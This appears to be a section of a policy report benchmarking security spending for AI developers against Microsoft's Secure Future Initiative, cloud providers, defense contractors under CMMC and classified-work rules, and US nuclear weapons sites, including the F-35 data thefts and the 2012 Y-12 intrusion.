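None of these rows describes Microsoft's security department. The 2,400 new jobs exclude existing security staff, and the 34,000 include much time from people in other jobs. Smith said that Microsoft had reassigned technical staff from across the company. "Equivalent" also means Microsoft added up parts of people's time, so more than 34,000 people probably worked on the program. Many companies would count some of their work, such as deleting unused applications and listing every device on the network,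 as IT maintenance.

The amounts aren't an annual budget either. Microsoft was already paying most of these engineers, so it mainly gave up the features they would otherwise have built. Chief executive Satya Nadella had told employees to choose security when it conflicted with other priorities, such as releasing new features. The estimates also leave out guards, hardware, software and payments to outside researchers who report flaws, but they include work that improves Microsoft's products. For example, the company planned to add many of the attack-detection methods it developed for its own systems to Defender, a product for customers.

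Microsoft had revenue of about $280 billion in the year to June 2025 and would have spent between 1.5% and 3.9% of that on the program, compared with Bank of America's 0.88% for cybersecurity. The comparison overstates Microsoft's relative spending, because the bank probably doesn't count every engineer who retires an old system.

Microsoft calls the program the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the claim because Microsoft didn't stop developing its core software, as it had for an earlier security campaign in 2002. Stopping development would have been a clearer sacrifice. But the claim that the program is the largest can't be checked without comparable counts of engineers from other companies, and Microsoft hasn't explained how it counted its own.

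### Results in the progress reports

Microsoft has published four progress reports, and all the results below are its own measurements.

| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in that resists phishing | – | 92% of employee productivity accounts | 99.6% of employees and devices | 99.97% of user/device pairs |
| Unused applications removed | 730,000 | – | – | 1.4 million |
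| Unused tenants (separate customer or test environments) removed | 5.75 million | 6.3 million | – | – |
| Tokens for Microsoft's own applications checked by standard software | 73% | 90% | – | – |
| New methods of detecting attacks | – | more than 200 | more than 50 | more than 100, for a total above 350 |
| Objectives at their target | – | – | – | 3 |
| Objectives nearing completion | – | 5 of 28 | 5 of 28 | 3 |
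| Objectives with significant progress | – | 11 | 12 | 12 |

Microsoft made the fixes most relevant to the 2023 theft early. By September 2024, it was creating, storing and automatically replacing its signing keys in dedicated hardware. It had also started keeping security logs for at least two years, which should help it trace any future key theft.

Other work has taken much longer. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists no objective as finished two years after the launch, and its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three. If there were still 28 objectives in July, ten had not even reached "significant progress". Money alone is unlikely to prepare a developer for state attackers within a year, although a younger company has fewer old systems to replace.

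Most of the measures show how widely Microsoft has installed a control, not how often it stops attackers. *Securing our future* (2026) reports that Microsoft's engineering defaults kept 83% of pipelines, the automated systems that build its software, from using unapproved sources of code. The other 17% could still let a malicious component in. If Microsoft had 300,000 user/device pairs, 99.97% coverage would leave 90 without the protection, and a capable attacker would look for them. Microsoft also changed what it counted between reports, from accounts to employees and devices and then to pairs, so part of the rise from 92% may come from the new definitions.

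An outside check on security controls would be more useful than more precise spending figures. The Board recommended that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, verify every year which controls the major cloud companies use and publish the results, including any refusal to answer.

### The pledges of 2021

Microsoft had promised large security investments well before the program began. In August 2021, technology executives met President Biden, and The White House's *Biden Administration and Private Sector Leaders Announce Ambitious Initiatives* (2021) lists what they offered:

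| Company | Offer | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $20 billion over five years | To build security into products from the start and "deliver advanced security solutions" |
| Google | $10 billion over five years | To expand zero-trust programs (which check every request, even from inside the network) and secure the software supply chain and open-source software |
| Amazon | No sum | Free public access to its staff security training, and free sign-in devices for cloud account holders |

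Both five-year terms ended in August 2026. The pledges don't show that either company spent the money, and the White House list gives no starting level or definition of what would count. Without a published account of the totals, $4 billion a year for Microsoft and $2 billion a year for Google should not be compared with other companies' figures as actual spending.

Much of Microsoft's $20 billion was probably for products it sells. Thurrott's *Microsoft CEO Meets with Biden, Agrees to Quadruple Cybersecurity Spending* quotes Nadella as writing that the money would "advance our security solutions". Microsoft's security business was already bringing in more than $10 billion a year, GeekWire reported. In a later report by The Mainstream, Microsoft security executive Vasu Jakkal described the $20 billion as a five-year investment in research and development, much of it in India. That averages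 $4 billion a year, which a company with $10 billion in annual security sales could easily spend on developing those products without making its own signing keys any safer.

Reuters described the pledge as a quadrupling of Microsoft's security spending. Microsoft had been spending $1 billion a year, though sources disagree about when that began. Kalember (2021), in *The Microsoft paradox*, dates it to 2015, while Security Boulevard's *Microsoft’s Opportunity to Reinvigorate Security Leadership* (2021) refers to a 2017 commitment. If Microsoft would have kept spending $1 billion a year anyway, only $15 billion of the $20 billion was new. Kalember argues that Microsoft contributes to security threats and then sells protection against them. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he is an executive at Proofpoint, a security company that competes with Microsoft in email security.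 However, the State Department did need a premium Microsoft license to discover a break-in that Microsoft's own errors had made possible.

The pledge also overlapped with the Secure Future Initiative for almost three years. At the salaries assumed above, the 31,000 engineer-years that Microsoft had reported by April 2025 would cost $6.2 billion to $10 billion, about a third to a half of the $20 billion pledged. If Microsoft counted those engineers towards the pledge, adding their cost to the $20 billion would count the same work twice.

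Google's pledge covers protection for both Google and others, because open-source software runs inside Google as well as hospitals, banks and rival AI developers. Amazon's offer mostly protects its customers, and it probably cost far less than Microsoft's or Google's pledge. A million sign-in devices at an assumed $20 each would cost $20 million.

### Security included in the price of cloud computing

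Amazon gave the devices to its customers because a cloud company can't secure a customer's accounts on its own. When an AI developer rents chips, the cloud provider guards the building, maintains the machines and secures the software that keeps customers apart. The developer decides who may log in, configures its own systems and watches for anyone copying its weights. The industry calls this division shared responsibility. The boundary depends on the service, and a developer that rents bare machines has to secure more of the software than one that uses a system the provider runs.

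Cloud customers pay for the provider's share of the security work as part of the price of renting computers. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If 1% of that paid for the providers' security, Anthropic would be buying about $180 million of security a year this way, more than the $85 million to $170 million estimated for its own security staff at ordinary salaries. The 1% is only an assumption, and the true share could be several times higher or lower.

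Providers can also include a protection in the basic price instead of charging extra for it, as the Board wanted cloud companies to do with security logs. A customer that had been paying $500,000 a year for those logs could then report a security budget $500,000 lower with the same protection, while one that had gone without them would be better protected and report no change in its budget.

A developer's own spending can't make up for failures in the provider's half of the work. No customer could have stopped the hackers from signing tokens with Microsoft's key, however much it spent. The State Department's logs and analysts let it notice the intrusion, but only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims. The Board found that the key could also have given the hackers access to some other applications that relied on Microsoft's sign-in system. A developer with valuable weights therefore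 has reason, before signing a contract, to ask a provider for its logs, prompt warnings and the right to test its controls. The developer's security spending should include the salaries of the people who negotiate and check these terms, even if it doesn't include the guards' salaries.

### Google's models inside a larger company

At Google, the AI developer and the cloud provider are parts of the same company. Suppose three invented developers have identical protection that costs $100 million a year in total. One rents its computing power, another owns its data centers, and the third is a division of a cloud company:

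| Yearly cost | Rents | Owns data centers | Division of a cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that protects models and research | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Staff laptops, sign-in and office networks | $30 million | $30 million | paid by the parent |
| Data center guards, hardware and infrastructure | in the rent | $30 million | paid by the parent |
| Visible in the developer's own security budget | $70 million | $100 million | $40 million |

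A reader who saw only the last row might think the developer with its own data centers took security two and a half times as seriously as the division.

An estimate that includes a share of the parent's security costs depends on how that share is calculated. Suppose the parent spends $1 billion a year on data center security and $500 million on protecting its offices and staff, while its AI division spends $40 million on its own security team. The division uses 20% of the chips and employs 3% of the people. Assigning data center security in proportion to chips and office security in proportion to people gives the division $200 million and $15 million, or $255 million with its own team. Assigning both in proportion to people gives a total of $85 million. If the parent would need the same guards and networks without the AI division, the extra cost of protecting the models is only the $40 million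 for the division's own team.

The parent's other businesses can also create risks that a smaller developer doesn't have. In 2021, the group behind the email theft entered Microsoft's corporate network through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought the year before. Microsoft believes the hackers had compromised the device before the purchase, and it gave the engineer access without noticing the compromise. An AI division may have to spend money separating its weights from the rest of the parent's network, while a company that only develops AI has fewer unrelated systems to isolate them from.

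Google also rents computing power to Anthropic, so the same guards may protect both companies' models. Adding an estimate of the security costs covered by Anthropic's rent to Google's full security costs would count those guards twice. An analyst comparing the two developers could start with the teams that directly protect models and research, which each company pays for itself, and list the shared costs separately with the method used to divide them.

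## Defense contractors: the cost of holding government secrets

The US government writes the security rules for companies that hold its secrets, checks that they comply, and pays much of the cost through contract prices. A cloud company's customers can ask how it protects their data, but they rarely write the rules. Defense contractors are a useful comparison for AI developers because foreign states try to steal from both. According to GAO, foreign entities try thousands of times a year to obtain classified information and technology from industry.

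### Three levels of protection

A contractor's security duties depend on the kind of government information it holds. Controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as an engineering drawing of an aircraft part, is sensitive but not classified. Classified information could damage national security if it got out, and a company needs government approval to hold it. A special access program puts further limits on classified work that the government considers exceptionally vulnerable.

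| | CUI | Classified information | Special access program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Contract clauses and NIST SP 800-171, a federal list of 110 security requirements | The industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117 | The same rule and the program's own instructions |
| People | Training and limits on access | Security clearances | Clearances and separate approval for each program |
| Rooms | Locked offices | Approved safes or closed areas; accredited rooms for intelligence material | Accredited rooms, often for one program only |
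| Networks | A protected company network, or a separate part of it | Separate networks that the government has authorized | Separate networks, often for one program only |
| Security officers | No set post | A facility security officer and an insider threat official | A program security officer as well |
| Checks | Self-assessments and some outside assessments | Government reviews and yearly self-inspections | Inspections by the program's own security staff |

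The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) turned the manual of requirements for classified work into a regulation. GAO reported that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees security for an estimated 90–95% of US classified contracts.

The government pays for the background investigations of contractors' employees. The contractor pays the staff who handle the applications, and also pays new employees while they wait to start secret work. A company can apply for clearances only if a government agency or another cleared contractor sponsors it for work that needs access to secrets. An AI developer without such work would have to hire a private firm to check its employees, and a private firm can't search intelligence files.

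Accredited rooms are expensive because they need soundproof walls, controlled doors, alarms and guards who can respond quickly. Suppose a room costs $1.6 million to build, lasts ten years and takes $90,000 a year to run, for a total of $250,000 a year. If 25 people work in it, the annual cost is $10,000 per person. If a special access program allows only five of them in, the cost rises to $50,000 per person. Isolated computing clusters at AI developers also raise costs because fewer people share each one.

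### Official estimates for unclassified data

The Defense Department has published cost estimates for its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program that checks whether contractors have the security measures their contracts already require. Under the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a company without a current passing result can't win a contract that includes a CMMC requirement. The department expected the contract rules to affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*.

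Level 1 covers basic contract information and 15 simple requirements. Level 2 covers CUI and all 110 requirements on the federal list. Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant for the most capable attackers. The department estimated these costs per company when it proposed the program in December 2023:

| | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, every year | nearly $6,000 | about $4,000 |
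| Level 2 self-assessment, three-year cycle | about $37,000 | about $49,000 |
| Level 2 outside assessment, three-year cycle | about $105,000 | about $118,000 |
| Level 3 government assessment, three-year cycle | about $10,000 | about $42,000 |
| Level 3 controls, one-time cost | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3 controls, recurring cost | $490,000 | $4.1 million |

For Levels 1 and 2, the table covers only the cost of proving that the controls exist. DefenseScoop reported the department's argument that contractors should already have paid for the controls, because earlier rules had required them by the end of 2017. A company that had ignored those rules would have to pay far more.

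The department estimated the cost of installing controls only for Level 3. A larger company would pay $118,000 to have 110 existing requirements checked and $21.1 million to install 24 new ones. The $21.1 million is far below the $85 million to $170 million that Anthropic's security staff might cost in a year. The estimate is a poor guide to the cost of protecting model weights from a state because Level 3 may apply to only part of a contractor's network and doesn't include hardware limits on outgoing data like those RAND lists for SL4.

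The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small companies, estimated total compliance costs of about $593,800 for a small company that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself (SBA, 2026). These figures are, respectively, more than five and more than ten times the department's Level 2 estimates. *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2026), from the SBA's independent Office of Advocacy, notes that the office had already told the department its estimates were too low.

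Most of the gap probably comes from counting different things, since the phrase "total compliance costs" suggests that SBA included the controls. The controls make up much of SBA's estimate, because a small company that assesses itself still pays $388,600, about two thirds of what it would pay with an outside assessor. SBA represents small companies, so it has a reason to prefer high estimates, while the department had a reason to keep the official cost of its own rule low.

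Market quotes fall between the two. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reported that the head of SmartCert, a five-person company, told a congressional hearing that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside Level 2 assessment and any repairs. Over the three years a certificate lasts, that is about $13,000 per employee a year, nearly three times what Bank of America spends per employee. SmartCert's tiny size probably explains much of the difference.

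### A certification program on hold

The Defense Department began the first phase of CMMC, which relies mainly on self-assessments, on November 10, 2025. The second phase was to bring in outside assessments for many contracts a year later. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department, suspended it on July 13, 2026. The pause was still in force at the time of the hearing on November 18.

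MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reported that the department blamed compliance costs for driving innovative companies out of defense work. SBA also pointed to a shortage of assessors, with about 100 for more than 120,000 small companies. If all those companies needed an outside assessment every three years, each assessor would have to complete about 400 a year. Many would qualify to assess themselves, so the actual workload would be smaller. Four months before the suspension, GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) had urged the department to address external factors that could impede the program.

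During the pause, contractors that hold CUI must still meet the 110 requirements, report attacks and pass the same duties on to certain subcontractors, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. A contractor that complies therefore saves the assessor's fee but still pays for the controls.

Contractors' complaints suggest that the fee is only part of the problem. When the department asked the public about CMMC, it received 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Respondents often mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information needs protection, according to the blog post *CMMC Pause*, in which Hive Systems, a company that sells CMMC services, summarizes a Federal News Network investigation. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a department task force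 has since proposed short- and medium-term changes, including clearer markings and a narrower restart of the second phase. The department hasn't approved any of them.

Unclear markings raise costs, and a larger budget won't fix the problem. If a customer marks a whole package of drawings as CUI when only one page is sensitive, the contractor has to protect every system that handles the package. At $3,000 per computer, a company with 200 computers would spend $600,000 to protect them all, but $60,000 to protect only the 20 that need the sensitive page. Separating the information isn't always possible. Allison Giddens, co-owner of the manufacturer Win-Tech, told the hearing that engineers can't neatly redact a drawing without removing details the supplier needs.

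Few contractors seem to have cut security because of the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that in a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2, while 20.3% had paused their spending on certification. At least three quarters reported no change in spending in each area of security surveyed. Redspin employs CMMC assessors, so it benefits when companies pursue certification, and its respondents may be keener on certification than most. Large contractors can also keep requiring certification from their suppliers, and only 10.6% of the subcontractors said that their customers had paused the requirement.

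Contractors that assess their own security can report it inaccurately. In November 2026 the spacesuit maker ILC Dover and a related company agreed to pay $13 million to settle government allegations about their security between 2018 and 2024. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that they had lacked required security plans, left controls unfinished and submitted inaccurate assessments while billing for their work. The government didn't have to identify a theft of data to obtain the settlement. A penalty of this size gives companies a reason to report honestly, but if the allegations are right, the weaknesses lasted for years before anyone acted.

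### What classified work costs industry

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, used to publish estimates of the cost of protecting classified information, both for industry as a whole and for the government. Its *2007 Report to the President* put industry's costs at $1.26 billion for fiscal 2007, based on a sample of 593 companies, and the government's at $8.65 billion. Industry's costs had risen by about 2% in a year and the government's by 4.8%.

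The Defense Department alone spent more than $300 billion on contracts that year, so the $1.26 billion was at most about 0.4% of contract spending. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the 0.69% of revenue in the IANS survey, because much of the $300 billion paid for food, fuel, construction and other work that involved no secrets. ISOO's figure also leaves out what contractors spent on protecting unclassified data and their own trade secrets. For a company that does mostly classified work, the percentage must be considerably higher.

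The Department of Defense's later *Supporting Statement B_ISOO Cost Collection* gives a target population of 3,888 cleared facilities for the survey behind these estimates. If the number was similar in 2007, the average facility spent about $324,000 a year. That average combines small offices with one safe and factories that build secret aircraft, so it is a poor estimate of spending at either.

The 2007 total is too old to serve as a current benchmark. ISOO was still estimating industry's costs in its *2011 Cost Report* (2012), and the law, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Cost reports* (2025), still requires the responsible agencies to collect contractors' costs every year and send them to ISOO. ClearanceJobs described the agencies' own reported costs for fiscal 2024 as volatile, particularly those for clearance investigations. A newer total for industry would need similar caution, because companies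 would still differ in what they counted.

### How the government pays

ISOO lists the $1.26 billion as industry's cost, but the government probably repaid much of it. Federal procurement rules have long treated guards, security equipment and the expense of meeting military security requirements as allowable costs, which a contractor may include in its charges if they are reasonable. A contractor can bill the cost of a secure room that serves one contract directly to that contract. Shared costs, such as the facility security officer's salary, go into overhead and are spread across contracts.

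Suppose a contractor pays its engineers $100 million a year and has $60 million of other overhead, so it adds 60 cents of overhead to each dollar of engineers' pay. Security costs another $3 million, which raises the rate to 63 cents. The table shows the effect on one contract, with a fee (the contractor's profit) that both sides set in advance at 8% of the expected cost:

| | Without security costs | With security costs |
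|---|---|---|
| Engineers' pay | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Overhead | $6,000,000 | $6,300,000 |
| Materials | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Expected cost | $20,000,000 | $20,300,000 |
| Fee | $1,600,000 | $1,624,000 |
| Contract price | $21,600,000 | $21,924,000 |

Security adds $324,000, or 1.5%, to the price. The contractor recovers the $300,000 it spends on security and earns another $24,000, so it has little reason to resist a security requirement that the customer has accepted.

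A defense contractor recovers some security costs more easily than others. Suppose it allocates these costs in proportion to its engineers' pay, with 60% going to contracts that reimburse actual costs, 30% to fixed-price government contracts and 10% to commercial work. If security costs rise by $1 million after it has agreed all its prices, the customers that reimburse actual costs pay $600,000 and the contractor absorbs $400,000. It can raise its next fixed-price bids if its competitors face the same increase.

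Small suppliers often work at fixed prices and have to pay for security before they win a contract. Spread over three years, SBA's figure of $593,800 is about $198,000 a year. A machine shop with $3 million in yearly sales, a third of them for defense, would have to raise its defense prices by about 20% to recover that. Some shops will give up defense work instead. ExecutiveGov reported that Lienert, an industry speaker, argued that the high prices assessors charge will eventually be passed on to the customer and taxpayers. He put the price of a practice Level 2 assessment at $40,000.

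### Why the comparison with AI developers is weak

AI developers sell to millions of customers, none of whom sets their security rules or reimburses their security costs. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on security and earns 2% of its revenue from the government. If it divided the cost among its customers as a contractor does, the government would pay $10 million. The developer would have to recover the other $490 million through its prices, which competitors could undercut, or raise it from investors.

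Contractors bidding for the same secret work must all meet the same requirements, so in principle none can win by spending less on protection. AI developers share no such minimum for protection against attacks by states. A developer that moves alone from SL3 towards SL4 takes on costs that its rivals avoid, and its customers may notice no difference in the product.

The losses also fall on different parties. A contractor that loses the drawings of a fighter jet can usually go on building the jet, while the air force has to live with a better-informed enemy. The government therefore has good reason to require more protection than the contractor would choose, and to pay for it. An AI developer that loses its weights loses some of its own lead, which gives it a commercial reason to protect them. But it wouldn't bear all the harm if a hostile state used the model, and this is the main argument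 for some public money. (At government-owned nuclear sites, the government already pays for security directly.)

A contractor's security spending ratio mostly reflects what its customer requires and has agreed to fund. An AI developer's board would learn more from a list of the controls for classified work and special access programs, with the cost of applying each one to the developer's own model weights. The board would also have to decide what is secret, which the government does for contractors. Model weights are a few large files, so they are easier to identify and separate than sensitive details scattered over thousands of drawings.

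### The F-35 thefts

The F-35 fighter is one of the most expensive weapons programs in history, and its contractors worked under industrial security rules from the start. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had nevertheless copied several terabytes of data about the aircraft's design and electronics, apparently through contractors' networks. Officials believed the intruders hadn't reached the program's most sensitive data, which was kept on computers with no internet connection.

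In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping two hackers in China steal military aircraft data from American contractors. The criminal complaint mentioned the F-35, the F-22 and the C-17 transport plane. In a report quoted in the complaint, the hackers claimed that the C-17 operation cost them 2.7 million yuan, or roughly $400,000. That is within the budget RAND assigns to OC3, its class for criminal groups and industrial spies. The hackers had reason to exaggerate their efficiency, and their figure may leave out equipment and training that somebody else paid for.

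The same year, an intruder took about 30 gigabytes of data, including some on the F-35, from an Australian subcontractor with around 50 employees. One person looked after the company's IT. The intruder got in through a flaw the company had not fixed for a year, and some of its internet-facing systems still had default passwords such as "admin". The Australian government said none of the data was classified.

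As far as the public record shows, these thefts involved unclassified data. They show that a program could follow the rules for classified information and still lose a great deal through ordinary networks and suppliers, but they are poor evidence that those rules failed. In 2013 the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, Frank Kendall, told senators that he was fairly confident about the protection of classified F-35 data and much less confident about the unclassified data. The thefts also don't show that the 110 requirements for CUI are ineffective, because contractors had until the end of 2017 to meet them. Fixing known flaws and changing default passwords would have cost little and made the Australian theft much harder.

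The size of the first theft is the most worrying detail for an AI developer. The intruders took several terabytes of F-35 data, which is about the size of a frontier model's weights. They encrypted the data on the way out, so investigators couldn't tell exactly what had been stolen. A large file is harder to steal only if the defender limits or monitors outgoing traffic.

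## US nuclear weapons laboratories: budgets set by a defined attacker

At its nuclear weapons sites, the US government defines an attacker and then pays for defenses that should defeat that attacker, whereas defense contractors work from the government's lists of security requirements. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency within the Department of Energy, is responsible for the laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons and the plants that build them. Private companies operate these sites, but the government owns the sites and pays for their security.

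### From the material to the budget

The Department of Energy starts by sorting nuclear material according to its "attractiveness", meaning how easily a thief could turn it into a bomb, and then its quantity. Category I material gets the strongest protection and Category IV the weakest.

| Attractiveness | Examples | Plutonium | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete weapons | Category I in any quantity | Category I in any quantity |
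| B | Weapon parts, metal ready for casting | Category I from 2 kg | Category I from 5 kg |
| C | Oxides, rich solutions | Category I from 6 kg | Category I from 20 kg |
| D | Material that needs a lot of processing | Category II from 16 kg | Category II from 50 kg |
| E | Very dilute or highly radioactive material | Category IV | Category IV |

Sites must also consider whether a thief could collect several small lots that add up to a higher category.

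The department then describes the attackers in a classified document called the design basis threat. The document draws on intelligence assessments and includes the number of attackers, their weapons and whether an employee helps them. Sites with more dangerous material must be able to defeat stronger attackers. After September 2001 the department took almost two years to issue a tougher version, in May 2003, and toughened it again in 2004.

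Each site's operator needs an approved security plan that lists the protection measures and the resources they require, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. To write the plan, analysts look for routes that attackers might take and compare how long the attackers would still need after the first alarm with how long the guards would need to reach them. For example, attackers might need one minute to cut a fence, two to cross open ground, three to break a door and five to open a vault. If the guards need six minutes, they will arrive in time when the first alarm sounds at the fence, but not when it sounds at the vault.

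| First alarm the guards act on | Time the attackers still need | Guards arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 11 minutes | 5 minutes early |
| Door | 8 minutes | 2 minutes early |
| Vault | 5 minutes | 1 minute late |

Arriving in time isn't enough, because the guards must also win the fight:

chance of stopping the attack = chance of arriving in time × chance of winning

If the guards have a 90% chance of arriving in time and an 80% chance of winning once there, the site stops 72% of such attacks. Better sensors, a stronger door, more guards or better-armed guards could raise that figure.

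Sites then test the plan. Some tests check a single alarm or one officer's knowledge. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attacking team fights the guards with weapons that fire no live rounds. If the defense fails, the site can ask for money to fix the weakness, post extra guards until it is fixed, or move the material elsewhere. Sandia had moved out all its Category I and II material by early 2008, and Livermore did the same by September 2012.

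The defined attacker therefore sets a minimum standard of protection, but other factors also affect the budget. The department attributes the increase in security spending in its 2027 request to growing weapons work, higher wages and new defenses against drones. Because the design basis threat is secret, outsiders can't check whether the total matches what is needed to defend against that attacker.

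### The budget request and the 2026 appropriation

NNSA's main security account, Defense Nuclear Security, pays for more than 2,200 guards and the protection of more than 6,000 buildings and 60,000 people. The department publishes cybersecurity on its own budget line, separate from other information technology. All amounts below are for fiscal years, which start in October of the previous calendar year.

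| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, with their training and equipment | 545 | 666 | 689 |
| Alarms, barriers and other physical systems | 190 | 235 | 251 |
| Information security | 72 | 80 | 62 |
| Personnel security | 64 | 77 | 83 |
| Nuclear material accounting | 53 | 64 | 65 |
| Planning, assessments and tests | 106 | 123 | 155 |
| Construction | 54 | – | – |
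| **Defense Nuclear Security** | **1,084** | **1,245** | **1,306** |
| Cybersecurity | 331 | 357 | 450 |
| Other information technology | 267 | 331 | 485 |
| Weapons budget | 19,293 | 20,378 | 27,441 |
| Defense Nuclear Security, share of weapons budget | 5.6% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| The same with cybersecurity | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.4% |

The figures in the 2027 column may differ considerably from what Congress finally provides. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reported in July that a House committee's bill would give the agency 17% less than it requested.

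The 2026 share also depends on how to count $3.9 billion that a separate law provided for the weapons budget, most of it for use that year. Adding all of it to the denominator lowers Defense Nuclear Security's share from 6.1% to 5.1%. The share falls in 2027 because the department asked for 35% more for weapons work but only 5% more for Defense Nuclear Security. Much of the weapons increase is for new production facilities, and construction doesn't require security spending in proportion to its cost.

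More than half of the security account goes to guards. Dividing the guard budget by 2,200 officers gives about $300,000 per officer, including vehicles, weapons, ammunition and training. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires about five officers once leave and training are counted, or $1.5 million a year.

Defense Nuclear Security and cybersecurity together cost about $26,700 per person at the sites in 2026, more than five times Bank of America's $4,700 per employee. Cybersecurity made up 52% of the combined budget for information technology and cybersecurity, compared with an average of 10.9% in the IANS survey. This comparison exaggerates the difference because NNSA pays for its weapons supercomputing from another account. Adding the 2027 supercomputing request for Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to the technology budget would lower cybersecurity's 2027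 share from 48% to 28%.

### Security at the individual sites

The totals in the next table come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). They include the department's other work at each site, such as energy research and environmental cleanup.

| Site | Department funding, 2026 | Defense Nuclear Security, 2026 | Share, 2026 | Share, 2027 request | IT and cybersecurity, 2026 |
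|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $5,125 million | $156 million | 3.1% | 2.4% | $41 million |
| Livermore | $2,646 million | $101 million | 3.8% | 3.2% | $84 million |
| Sandia | $3,205 million | $95 million | 3.0% | 2.5% | $63 million |
| Pantex | $1,182 million | $180 million | 15.2% | 13.2% | $14 million |
| Y-12 | $2,423 million | at most $378 million | at most 15.6% | at most 15.3% | – |

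The Y-12 figures are the security account minus the other sites' shares, so they may include money managed from headquarters. The last column combines cybersecurity with ordinary IT, so adding it to the security column would overstate the cost of protection.

Pantex in Texas assembles and dismantles complete weapons, and Y-12 in Tennessee processes and stores bomb-grade uranium. Pantex spends about five times as large a share of its funding on security as Los Alamos and Sandia do. Los Alamos also has Category I material because it makes plutonium weapon cores, but its large research budget lowers security's share.

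Sandia's percentage is too high because it leaves out the laboratory's work for other agencies. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, an advocacy group, puts this work at about $1.6 billion a year in its chart *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026). These customers also pay a share of site security, which the department estimated at $27 million for 2026. Adding the outside work to the budget and the customers' share to security spending lowers the percentage from 3.0% to 2.5%. The same correction barely changes the percentage at Los Alamos, where the group estimates outside work at only $225 million in its *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*.

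### What the accounts leave out

The largest omission is the cost of moving weapons and nuclear material between sites. Armed federal agents escort the shipments, which travel in specially built trailers. This program has its own budget account, with $449 million for 2026. Including it raises security's share of the weapons budget from 7.9% to 10.1%.

Another program guards against sabotage of the weapons, for example through a tampered component. NNSA's 2026 funding for it is about $109 million, excluding Y-12. An AI developer has a similar problem if someone tampers with a model during training.

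Some security spending is included in the cost of buildings. Los Alamos plans an office for plutonium engineers with 323 workstations, at least 80% of them for classified work, at a total cost of $89.9 million, or about $278,000 per workstation. The estimate doesn't list security separately, so it can't be used to work out how much less an ordinary office would cost.

Security spending can also move between accounts. The Defense Nuclear Security account grew by $161 million, or 15%, in 2026. Its spending at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina rose from $10 million to $131 million that year, while security money in the site's cleanup budget fell from $170 million to $71 million. Most of the account's growth was probably a transfer from the cleanup budget. Excluding Savannah River, the account grew by less than 4%.

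### The intrusion at Y-12

Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores the country's bomb-grade uranium. They were Michael Walli, Greg Boertje-Obed and Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun. They didn't get inside, but they hung banners and hammered on the wall. Security Magazine reported that they also defaced it with spray paint and blood.

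Security at the site cost about $150 million a year at the time. The activists had bolt cutters and hammers, which puts them at the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers and far below any terrorist team the design basis threat might describe.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "multiple system failures on several levels". Officers responded to alarms with "troubling displays of ineptitude", and the site had failed to maintain critical security equipment, including a camera that should have shown the intruders but had been out of order for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. In terms of the timing example, the fence alarm went off, but the defenders did not use the time it gave them to respond.

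The inspector general also criticized the site for relying too much on compensatory measures, such as posting a guard where a sensor is broken. These measures can make a badly maintained site look well funded. If a $50,000 repair takes a year and an extra guard post covers the gap, the site spends $1.5 million more on security that year and is probably no safer than with a working sensor.

New equipment did not guarantee security either. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the advocacy group POGO, quotes another finding by the inspector general, that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on its physical security system without meeting NNSA's requirement to integrate the site's security and access controls.

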